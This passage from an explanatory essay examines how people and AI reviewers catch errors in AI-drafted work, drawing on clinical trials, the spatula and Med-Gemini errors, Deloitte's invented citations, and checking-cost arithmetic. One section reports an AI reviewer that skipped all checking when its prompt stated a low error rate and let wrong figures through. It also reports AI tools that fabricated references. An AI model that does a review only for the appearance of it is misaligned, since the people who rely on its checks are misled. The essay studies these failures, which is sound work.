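| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. Both groups had correct advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole 11.6-point gap in the reasoning score came from the three flawed cases, where the gap would be about 23 points. Using ChatGPT was also optional. About 70 per cent of the participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the flawed-advice group may never have read the errors.

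The researchers planted the errors and measured how physicians responded to them, so it matters little that ChatGPT-4o is now an old model and that current models would make fewer mistakes of their own.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who heard the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague might do just as badly. The trial shows that wrong advice lowers physicians' accuracy, but not that the advice is more harmful when it comes from a machine, because both groups got their advice from AI. To test that, researchers could give a third group the same flawed text and say that a senior colleague wrote it.

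If the errors occur because physicians trust machines too much, warnings about AI should help. If they occur because any ready-made answer sways people, hiding the answer at first should work better, including for a colleague's draft. The 20-hour course did not prevent the errors, which suggests that general warnings are not enough. But every physician in the trial had taken it, so it may have reduced errors without eliminating them.

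The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Experience only partly helps reviewers avoid being led by an AI's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

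| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. This experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu could raise the same objection to it.

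### Warning the reader with a coloured signal

The team that ran the ChatGPT trial then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They randomised 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both groups reviewed six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for each recommendation, with a coloured signal.

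Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) supplied the ratings. Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial gives the rule for the colours:

- Red: the models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange: it is above that level but below 100 per cent.
- Green: all three models are 100 per cent confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80 per cent. Ratings of 90, 70 and 65 average 75, so the signal would be red. If the ratings were 95, 90 and 85, the average would be 90 and the signal would be orange.

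The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average, and the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The cue probably helped, though perhaps only slightly. The group received the accuracy figure and the coloured signal together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference.

It is also unclear whether the cue made physicians reject correct advice more often. The reported result in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is one difference between the groups, without a separate figure for the cases in which ChatGPT was right. If the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, they could have arisen in very different ways:

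- A gain of 15.2 points on the three flawed cases and no change on the other three
- A gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 4.8 points on the others

In the second case, the cue would have made physicians too suspicious of good advice. The loss could outweigh the gain in a clinic, where far fewer than half of the recommendations are probably wrong. A hospital considering such a cue should ask for both figures.

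The signal can also fail when the rating models make the same mistake, and GPT-5.1 helped rate recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In the trial, the researchers planted the errors, and a model may detect a planted error more easily than one it would make itself.

### Does it help to answer first?

Experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggest that people rely less on wrong advice if they form their own answer before seeing it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Both physicians and laypeople deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first, and physicians deferred especially strongly when an explanation from a language model came first.

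In the same study, the effect of the explanations depended on the reader's knowledge. They improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady despite the bad advice. Xu thinks experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers may treat the explanation as evidence.

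A randomised trial of 70 US clinicians gives less support for answering first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared clinicians who read a diagnosis from a version of GPT-4 before giving their own with clinicians who answered first. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians using only ordinary references scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

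These results can be reconciled. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so deferring to it usually helped. Answering before seeing the AI's answer should help most when the AI is wrong, and an average across cases where its advice is mostly correct can hide that benefit.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

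The purpose of the review is to find the tool's errors, and a reviewer who always defers to the tool finds none of them. A test that reports only average accuracy can still make deference look like the best policy. From the study's counts, a physician who adopted the tool's answer every time would have scored about 87.5 per cent, better than the physicians did by using their judgement.

Answering first did not protect the physicians when a source seemed to back the tool:

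| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the tool | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, tool right | Corrected the answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Corrected it in 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, tool wrong | Kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | Kept it in 23 of 25 (92%) |

In 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of this pattern. Still, sources need careful reading. On the questions that three physicians rated, only 61 per cent of the individual sources supported the tool's answer, according to a majority of the raters.

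Anyone who answers first should also keep that answer from the AI until it has given its own. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first and 48 per cent when the clinician did. When the clinician went first, the AI had seen their diagnoses and probably anchored on them, so its agreement was much weaker confirmation.

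### How many planted errors reviewers catch

Approving a finished text differs somewhat from diagnosing a case with advice. Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing it when they planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and had physicians review the drafts. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. People may therefore be less prone than AI judges to overlook what is missing, although the similar rates don't show that the physicians caught most errors of either kind.

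*For the record*, a review of AI scribes and similar tools, reaches a different conclusion, citing simulation studies that suggest omissions may be particularly hard to notice. The type of document could explain the difference. A doctor reviewing a reply has the patient's question on the screen, which suggests what the reply should cover. To review a consultation note, the doctor has to remember the conversation or go back to the transcript.

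Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record* cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in hospitals that have tried AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so a reviewer has more text in which to miss an error.

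*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured detection of AI errors in more detail. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They scored the videos alone first, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told participants that the AI could be wrong and to verify its scores, but didn't tell them that anyone had planted errors.

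For each score, the experts recorded how far they agreed with the AI, and Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the expert clearly disagreed. The experts caught 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

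Even when the score was wrong by four points, the full range of the 1-to-5 scale, the experts accepted it or failed to reject it nearly half the time, despite having watched the video and written down their own score. Judging a video is partly subjective, so people might do better with a dose or a date that they can look up.

The experts also rarely changed their own scores, revising 21 per cent of them after seeing a planted error and 17 per cent after seeing a correct AI score. Leaving a score unchanged was often the right response to a planted error, since the expert had formed it independently. Only 17 per cent of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the right one, or about 11 of 312 ratings. By this measure, writing down a score first seems to have protected the experts quite well, though the study had no group that saw the AI's scores first.

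The low revision rate was a drawback when the AI was right. In a video about cell division, the narrator put DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI system flagged it. A reviewer who never changes an answer gains nothing from the draft, so reviewers should recheck the evidence when they disagree with the draft.

### A procedure for reading a draft

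The findings suggest a way to review the ibuprofen reply, or any draft in which an error could do harm:

1. Write down your own answer before you open the draft. The doctor reads the patient's question and her list of medicines, and writes "No ibuprofen, she takes warfarin." For a calculation, this is the place for a rough estimate.
2. List what the finished text must contain. The reply needs a clear answer, the reason for it, something else the patient can do about her knee, and when she should seek help. For a consultation note, the list would include allergies, current medicines, test results and follow-up.
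3. Open the draft and look for each item on the list. Mark it as present, partly present or absent.
4. Open the original source for each critical value. A value is critical if someone could come to harm when it is wrong, such as a dose, its unit, an allergy or the word "no" in a test result. Confirm that the source covers this patient and this use, as well as containing the same number.
5. Where your answer and the draft differ, return to the evidence and find out why before changing either one.
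6. Record a reason for accepting the draft. "Dose matches the hospital letter of 3 June" is useful because a colleague can check it, whereas "looks fine" is not.

In the ibuprofen example, the first step already exposes the error. If the doctor had skipped it, the list could still have helped, because he would have found no reason in the draft why ibuprofen was safe for this patient.

Researchers have tested some of these steps, but mostly on other tasks:

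| Step | Evidence | What remains a matter of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Write your own answer first | Tested on diagnosis, with mixed results. Xu and colleagues found less deference, while Everett and colleagues found no overall gain | That it helps people who review notes, letters and reports |
| List what must be present | Fox and colleagues found that it helped AI judges to find omissions | That it helps human reviewers |
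| Open the source for each critical value | Chanda and colleagues found that a source that seems supportive can help or mislead | That confirming one value against the original record avoids the problem |
| Record a reason for accepting | None of the trials above tested it | That having to name the evidence makes people look for it |

Answering before opening the AI's draft takes some time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be chance. The gap grew to a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, all from the group that had to answer first. People will probably skip this step on a busy day unless the software keeps the draft closed until they have typed something.

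Checking the source should take the reviewer as little effort as possible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A link beside each dose would help if it opened the line in the record that the dose came from. A link to a 40-page file would still leave the reviewer most of the work of finding that line.

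The last step could easily become a formality, with reviewers pasting the same sentence into every record. A department can check for this by choosing ten accepted drafts a month and tracing each recorded reason to its source.

An organization can also test the six-step procedure on its own old drafts. Someone takes 40 of them, plants one error in each of 20, and makes half of those errors omissions. Two groups of reviewers then read all 40, one in the usual way and the other using the six steps. If the second group catches more errors without objecting to many more of the correct drafts, the procedure is probably worth the extra minutes.

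## What generalists can catch and what needs a specialist

The physicians in these trials knew their field, and wrong advice still misled many of them. A second specialist may read a draft much as the first did. Another option is to add a generalist reviewer from outside the field.

Suppose a council is about to publish a report on a new bus lane, which a transport planner wrote with an AI tool. According to the summary, the lane will save its 8,000 daily passengers 1.2 million hours a year. A generalist might work out what that means for one passenger:

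- 1,200,000 hours ÷ 8,000 passengers = 150 hours each per year
- 150 hours ÷ 250 working days = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes a day

If passengers spend about 40 minutes a day on the route, the lane can't save them 36 minutes. The tool has probably misplaced a decimal point, since 120,000 hours would give a believable 3.6 minutes.

The report also compares the lane's costs in 2026 prices with its benefits in 2010 prices, which makes the benefits look too small. Both columns have pound signs and add up correctly, so the generalist sees nothing wrong. A transport economist would look for the price year straight away.

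### The arguments for and against

The main argument for a generalist is that specialists may read what they expect to read. A planner who has read hundreds of such reports knows roughly what the summary will say and may skim it. An outsider has to ask what the number means, or how a baby could drink the large glass of water on the New Zealand label.

Outsiders sometimes know things the specialist doesn't. Patients noticed many of the mistakes in AI scribes' notes, probably because they know things like which medications they take.

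One argument against having an outsider check the work is that they can't recognise a wrong convention, such as mixing price years. Another is that they may query every unfamiliar term, and a specialist who has answered 14 needless questions may not give the fifteenth much thought.

The third is deference. The nurse in San Francisco gave the 39 tablets despite her doubts, and a generalist has even more reason to assume the specialist knows best.

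### Experiments with novices and experts

Some experimental evidence suggests that experts overlook things. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, fingerprint experts and novices compared pairs of prints, and the final comparison included an image of a gorilla. When the gorilla covered most of the print, more novices than experts noticed it. When it was small, slightly more experts noticed it, but the difference could be due to chance.

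The experts may have missed the large gorilla because they were concentrating on fine details, which was a sensible way to compare prints. The gorilla had nothing to do with whether the prints matched, whereas a tenfold error in a report matters to the expert's task, so the result may not apply to checking reports.

In other experiments, experts did better than non-experts, especially when an error broke a rule of their field. *Cross-modal music integration in expert memory* tested how well people noticed altered notes when they compared a written score with a recording. The experts made fewer mistakes overall, and fewer still when the altered note broke a musical rule. Breaking a rule made no difference to the non-experts' results, presumably because they didn't recognise the violation.

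| Task | Novices or non-experts | Experts or professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a gorilla covering most of a fingerprint | 9 of 20 noticed | 2 of 20 noticed |
| Notice a small gorilla | 4 of 20 noticed | 6 of 20 noticed |
| Detect an altered note that breaks a musical rule | 46% wrong | 16% wrong |
| Detect an altered note that breaks no rule | 45% wrong | 27% wrong |
| Find clerical errors in a spreadsheet | 11% found | 17% found |

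*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* compared professionals with students from an earlier experiment. The professionals corrected 25 per cent more formula errors and 25 per cent more violations of the spreadsheet's rules, but both groups missed most of the four clerical errors. A 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues found no advantage for experts on formula errors. The results may differ because participants in the 1993 study rated their own expertise, whereas the professionals in the later study had known industry experience.

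*Don't overthink it*, an eye-tracking study of people looking for errors in business process diagrams, gives less clear evidence. Experts diagnosed notation mistakes, such as an invalid symbol, faster than other kinds of error. There was no significant result for errors of meaning, and experts did not spend significantly less time on the diagrams than novices.

These results suggest that specialist knowledge helps most with errors that break a field's rules and may help little with clerical ones. However, none of these experiments tested a generalist reviewer. The novices were untrained in the task, were not chosen for being careful with numbers, and had no list of questions to ask. Direct evidence on generalists who review professional work seems thin, so much of the case for using them rests on reasoning and examples of individual errors.

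In the music experiment, people judged wrongly 21 per cent of the time when the score and the recording were presented together, and 47 per cent of the time when one followed the other. Any reviewer comparing a report's text with its tables should therefore put them side by side instead of scrolling between them.

### A multiplication error about black plastic

In autumn 2024, newspapers told readers to throw out their black plastic spatulas because a study by Toxic-Free Future, a US non-profit, and the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam had found flame retardants in household products. Manufacturers had probably used recycled plastic from old electronics.

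Researchers estimated that someone who cooked with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms (ng) a day of the flame retardant BDE-209. They compared this with the US reference dose, the amount unlikely to pose any health risk, which is 7,000 ng per kilogram of body weight per day. They calculated the dose for a 60 kg adult as 42,000 ng a day, but 7,000 × 60 is 420,000.

In *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) corrected the multiplication. The original paper had said that the intake "would approach" the reference dose, but the corrected version puts it an order of magnitude below that dose. In September 2025 the journal published a second correction, to the estimated intake.

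| | Original paper | After the first correction | After the second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated intake | 34,700 ng a day | 34,700 ng a day | 7,900 ng a day |
| Reference dose for a 60 kg adult | 42,000 ng a day | 420,000 ng a day | 420,000 ng a day |
| Intake as a share of the reference dose | 83% | 8% | 2% |

Joe Schwarcz, a chemist who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, drew attention to the multiplication error. WHYY's *How does electronic waste end up in black plastic kitchen utensils?* reports that he has taught a course on plastic for many years and that others noticed the error too. New Zealand's food safety agency also spotted it and contacted the journal, according to RNZ's *Error in viral black plastic spatula study results in ten-fold overestimation* (2024).

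A generalist with a calculator could have found this error. Working backwards would also have exposed it, because 42,000 ÷ 7,000 = 6, and 6 kg is the weight of a baby. Schwarcz's expertise probably helped him decide where to look. He explains in the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* that the word "harmful" made him want to compare the actual exposure with a harmful dose. Someone who has never studied chemistry can learn to ask for that comparison.

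The error in the intake was harder to find. In the second correction, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) explain that they had misinterpreted a formula from an earlier study of kitchen utensils. The formula multiplies the concentration of BDE-209 in the plastic by the share that passes into hot oil (0.117) and by a further factor of 0.27:

250,000 ng/g × 0.117 × 0.27 = about 7,900 ng a day

The concentration here is the median of four contaminated utensils. *A Failed Quest*, an essay by Mark Jones, argues that the original figure came from the average of 20 products, including toys and hair accessories. With that average, 1,095,000 ng/g, the formula gives about 34,600. Jones is probably right, because this is so close to 34,700, but he reports that the researchers maintain they used the median for kitchen items.

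Jones is retired, has presented his criticisms at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, and writes with detailed knowledge of plastics. A generalist would probably not have known that the formula applies only to plastic in hot oil. But anyone who saw the working could have asked why an estimate about cooking involved a hair clip.

Asking which part of a utensil was tested is another check that needs no chemistry. The second correction also disclosed that the four samples came from the utensils' grips. Jones objects that grips don't go into hot oil. Liu and colleagues reply that the earlier study included grips too, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether grips touch hot oil during cooking.

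RNZ's article about the miscalculation contains a separate error. The researchers screened 203 products, chose the 20 most likely to contain flame retardants, and found them in 17, which is 85 per cent of the 20 but only 8 per cent of the 203. RNZ reported that they found the chemicals in about 85 per cent of all 203 products. A generalist could have prevented this error by checking which products the percentage referred to.

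### A part of the brain that does not exist

In May 2024, Google researchers published a paper on Med-Gemini, a family of AI models for medicine. In one example, the AI read a head scan and reported damage that a radiologist had missed. It described the damage as an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning an old stroke in a part of the brain called the basilar ganglia. The brain has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, but no basilar ganglia.

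Bryan Moore, a board-certified neurologist and researcher with expertise in AI, reported the mistake to Google. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals had reviewed it before publication. It is unclear why none of them noticed the mistake. Tangermann writes in *Doctors Horrified After Google's Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part* that it went uncaught for more than a year, but according to The Verge, Moore read the paper early on. The mistake probably took a year to become widely known.

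People disagree about how serious the "basilar ganglia" error is. Corrado and Barral (2024), in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, call "basilar" a common mis-transcription that the model learned from its training data, and say the meaning is unchanged. Maulin Shah, the chief medical information officer of a US hospital group, considers the error very dangerous, and doctors treat problems in the basal ganglia and the basilar artery differently. Google's explanation is plausible because "ganglia" points to the basal ganglia, but a reader would need to know the anatomy to work that out.

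A generalist would probably have missed this error. "Basilar" and "ganglia" are both real words, so a spelling checker would accept them. *Thinking is Bad* reports that even with ordinary vocabulary, proofreaders find 85 to 95 per cent of the mistakes that produce a non-word but only about 70 per cent of those that produce another real word. The second rate is presumably lower when the reader knows neither the wrong word nor the right one.

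Looking up every anatomical term would have caught the mistake, but only if the generalist used a proper reference such as a medical dictionary. If Google is right that the mistake is common, a web search could find genuine reports that contain it, and the generalist might take those as confirmation.

This case also shows that "specialist" is too broad a label. A paper can have dozens of expert authors and still lack someone who knows brain anatomy and is assigned to check the example scans. A team that wants a specialist review should name the specialty it needs and the pages to be reviewed.

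### Books and papers that nobody wrote

The consultancy Deloitte charged the Australian government A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients. The report, which the government published in July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment (Associated Press, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*). Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of the fee.

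Christopher Rudge, who found the false references, researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney and is deputy director of its health law centre (Fortune, 2025). Graell (2025), in *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government*, reports that Rudge didn't recognise any of the book titles and that some of the essays had strange names. He knocked on colleagues' doors to ask whether they had written the works listed under their names, and concluded that three of the references did not exist.

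Rudge noticed the problem while reading because of knowledge of the field, but a generalist could have found it by searching for each title in a library catalogue. The corrected version drops more than a dozen false references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Suppose a report has 100 references, 12 of them false, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take five hours, while checking 20 at random would take one hour and have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one false reference. After finding one, the reviewer should check the rest.

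A generalist could also have searched the published judgment for the quoted words and checked the spelling of the judge's name, which the report got wrong. Other faults took more knowledge to catch. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI* reports that some of the advice was inconsistent with the research it cited. To judge that, a reviewer has to read the research and understand how it bears on the advice, which probably takes a lawyer or a welfare researcher in this field.

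### Questions for a generalist

A generalist can take these six questions to any report, without doing the full hand check of every number:

| Question | What to do | An error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| What does the number count, and per what? | Write out the unit and the group it covers, such as "ng per kilogram per day" or "per cent of the 20 products tested" | The 85 per cent that became a share of 203 products |
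| Do the totals and simple sums work? | Add up the columns and redo any multiplication that the text gives in full | 7,000 × 60 = 42,000 |
| What does it come to for something familiar? | Divide by people, days, lorries or tablets | A bus lane that saves 36 minutes of a 40-minute journey |
| Do the text, the tables and the summary agree? | Put them side by side and mark each number that appears twice | A figure for kitchen utensils that really covers toys and hair accessories |
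| Does each source exist, and does it contain the words or figures quoted? | Find it in a library catalogue or on the publisher's or court's own site | Deloitte's false references and court quotation |
| What would change if the figure were ten times smaller? | Ask the author which conclusion or decision depends on it | A safety warning that rests on one multiplication |

The last question shows how much a number matters. If the council would not build the bus lane with a tenth of the time saving, someone who knows the field should recalculate the figure before publication. Otherwise, an error of that size is embarrassing but harmless.

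The plastics study shows that whether an error matters can depend on which conclusion is being checked. Megan Liu, one of the researchers, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the mathematical error did not affect the study's findings, conclusions or recommendations. *How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic kitchen utensils* (2024), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, asks whether a tenfold error really makes no difference.

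Liu has a point, since the study was designed to find out whether the products contained flame retardants, and the reference dose has no bearing on that. Schwarcz also thinks such products should not contain them. But someone deciding whether to throw out a spatula needs to know how the exposure compares with a safe dose, and that figure changed from 83 per cent of the dose to 8 per cent. Schwarcz said the risk would not be enough to make him discard his own.

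None of the six questions would reveal the mixed price years in the bus report. A generalist's approval should therefore list the questions they asked, so that nobody mistakes it for a specialist's review.

### Handing a doubt to a specialist

A generalist who finds something odd should describe it without trying to correct it. A useful note gives the place, the figure, the reason for the doubt and a date for the reply. For the bus lane it might read:

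"Page 4 gives a total of 1.2 million hours saved by 8,000 passengers. That is 36 minutes each per working day, on a journey of about 40 minutes. Could you please show the calculation or correct the figure by Thursday?"

This is easier to answer than "Are you sure about the time savings?", which invites a simple yes. The specialist should then give one of three replies:

- The figure is wrong. The reply gives the right one and lists every place where it has to change.
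- The figure is right. The reply includes the calculation or the source, so that someone else can follow it.
- The specialist can't tell. The figure stays out of the report until someone can.

"That's standard in our field" is an acceptable reply only if the specialist cites a reference that supports it. The generalist can usually judge whether the reply answers the question, and doesn't have to judge whether the specialist is right. Asking for evidence also makes deference less of a problem, because the generalist doesn't have to win an argument.

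These rules are based on reasoning rather than a trial, but the cases offer some support. Jones first published an article about the plastics study, which got little notice. He then wrote to the journal's editor, who passed the letter to the researchers. They admitted an error and proposed the second correction. The letter worked better than the article, probably because it went to someone who could require an answer. Jones also thought the journal should retract the paper, but it didn't.

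Moore's experience shows why the reply should list every place that needs changing. He contacted the authors and raised the error on LinkedIn. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without saying so. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored "basilar" and added an explanation. The research paper still contained the error, without a note, when The Verge covered the mistake in August 2025.

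If the specialist wrote the draft, they may want to defend it. When the generalist still can't follow the reply and the figure matters, a second specialist who had no part in the work should read the question and the answer.

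## Deciding how much to check and who is responsible

An organization that tries to check everything thoroughly will run out of people, and its reviewers will probably start skimming. Four facts about a figure help to decide how much checking it deserves:

- how likely it is to be wrong
- how much harm it does if the error gets through
- whether anyone can undo that harm
- what the check costs

How much checking an AI tool's output needs depends on whether people can correct a mistake before it does harm, as well as on how often the tool is wrong. A child's dose may need a full recalculation even if the tool is wrong only one time in a thousand, because nobody can take the drug back after the child swallows it. A quick look may be enough for an early budget estimate, even with an error rate of one in ten, since people will revise the estimate several times before they spend any money.

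### When a check pays for itself

If an error would only waste time, simple arithmetic shows whether checking for it is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of an AI-drafted one-page brief containing nine figures from three companies' accounts. Looking up a figure takes 3 minutes, and a wrong figure that reaches the client wastes 10 hours.

- Checking all nine figures: 9 × 3 = 27 minutes
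- One error that escapes: 10 × 60 = 600 minutes
- Break-even error rate: 27 ÷ 600 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent

If 10 per cent of drafts contain a wrong figure, leaving a draft unchecked loses an average of 60 minutes later on, so the full 27-minute check saves time. If only 2 per cent do, the average loss is 12 minutes, and the full check takes more time than it saves.

This assumes that the check finds every error. More generally, a check pays when:

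chance of error × share of errors the check finds × cost of an escaped error > cost of the check

If the reviewer finds only 60 per cent of errors, the break-even rate rises to 27 ÷ (0.6 × 600), or 7.5 per cent.

The same arithmetic can show whether an AI tool saves time at all. Lijo applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task and made 24.5 more errors per 100 tasks:

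11.5 minutes ÷ 0.245 = about 47 minutes

The tool therefore saved time only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct. GPT-4 is an old model, but a department can do this calculation with its own times and error counts.

Even a partial check can be worthwhile, because a checker usually finds more errors in the first few minutes than in the last few. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. If *k* is 5 minutes, a checker finds 63 per cent of errors in 5 minutes, 86 per cent in 10 minutes and 95 per cent in 15 minutes.

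Suppose an error that gets past the checker wastes 10 hours, and one the checker finds takes 10 minutes to repair. A simple model then predicts that someone whose tool errs in 10 per cent of drafts should check each draft for about 12 minutes. If the tool errs in 1 per cent, 50 seconds is enough. Either way, about 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with an error, so the better tool saves time without making the finished work more accurate. In this model, accuracy improves when errors are quicker to find, for example because each figure links to the line it came from. These predictions change somewhat under different assumptions about how people search for errors.

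The model also suggests that it is better to trust a tool too little than too much. If the tool errs in 10 per cent of drafts, someone who believes the rate is 1 per cent loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, mostly from errors that checking misses, while someone who believes every draft is wrong loses 7 minutes to unnecessary checking.

### AI reviewers that stopped looking

Lijo also tested how an AI reviewer responds to a stated error rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs of the kind described above, some with one planted error, and the prompt gave the same costs. When Lijo told it the true error rate, its behaviour followed the arithmetic:

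| Stated error rate | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|
| 2% | Checked nothing in about three reviews out of four |
| 5% | Checked every line in 54% of reviews |
| 10% or more | Checked every line in every review |

In 96 per cent of the reviews, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything, although a partial check would sometimes have been better. In a separate test, a single look-up exposed 32 per cent of the planted errors. At an error rate of 5 per cent, one look-up takes 3 minutes and the errors it misses lose about 20 more on average, for a total of 23 minutes. A full check takes 27 minutes, and not checking loses an average of 30.

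Lijo told the reviewer that 3 per cent of drafts had errors when the true rate was 30 per cent. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the reviewer knew the true rate. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to an average loss of 135 minutes later.

Warning the model to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so lack of skill was not the problem.

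This preprint by one researcher tested a single model that followed costs given in its prompt, so it doesn't show how people would behave. But it gives a good reason to keep claims about a tool's accuracy out of an AI reviewer's instructions, unless the claims come from recent audits of the same kind of work.

### When the loss is a death

Averaging the harm from errors can obscure a fatal one. Suppose a hospital's AI tool calculates 10,000 doses a year and gets ten wrong. Checking every dose for 5 minutes would take 833 hours. If the hospital counts each error as 10 lost hours, the ten errors add up to 100 hours and the check looks wasteful. But if nine of the errors are harmless and the tenth would kill a patient, the 833 hours of checking would save a life, provided the check finds that error.

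Giving more weight to the fatal error would change the result, but an average would still treat a death as a loss that gains elsewhere can offset. The time staff saved on the other 9,999 doses does nothing for the patient who dies, whereas a firm can recover ten lost hours on its next job. The calculation also depends on an error rate that is very hard to measure when fatal errors are rare.

For harm that nobody can reverse, it is safer to decide which checks every item must pass and then look for the cheapest way to do them. Cost still matters, because a pharmacist who spends an hour recalculating harmless figures has an hour less for dangerous ones. An organization might start with something like this:

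| Work from an AI tool | If an error escapes | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Notes for an internal meeting | Someone corrects them next week | Read them and estimate any figure that stands out |
| Cost estimate for a bid | The firm loses money, perhaps a lot | Hand check of every total, and an independent calculation of the largest items |
| Figure in a published report | Readers may act on it before they see a correction | A generalist's questions, and a specialist for any figure that a conclusion depends on |
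| Dose of a high-risk drug | The patient may die | Software limits and an independent calculation from the original records, for every dose |

The table rests on reasoning, and each organization should adjust it after measuring its own errors.

### Using AI to decide what people check

Once an organization has decided how many hours it can spend on checking, AI can help it choose what to check. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6 per cent or more of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff review cases before benefits are paid, but they can't review every case.

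The simulation compared three ways of choosing what to review:

- Risk scores: a statistical model ranks households by their chance of an error, and staff search chosen parts of the riskiest files.
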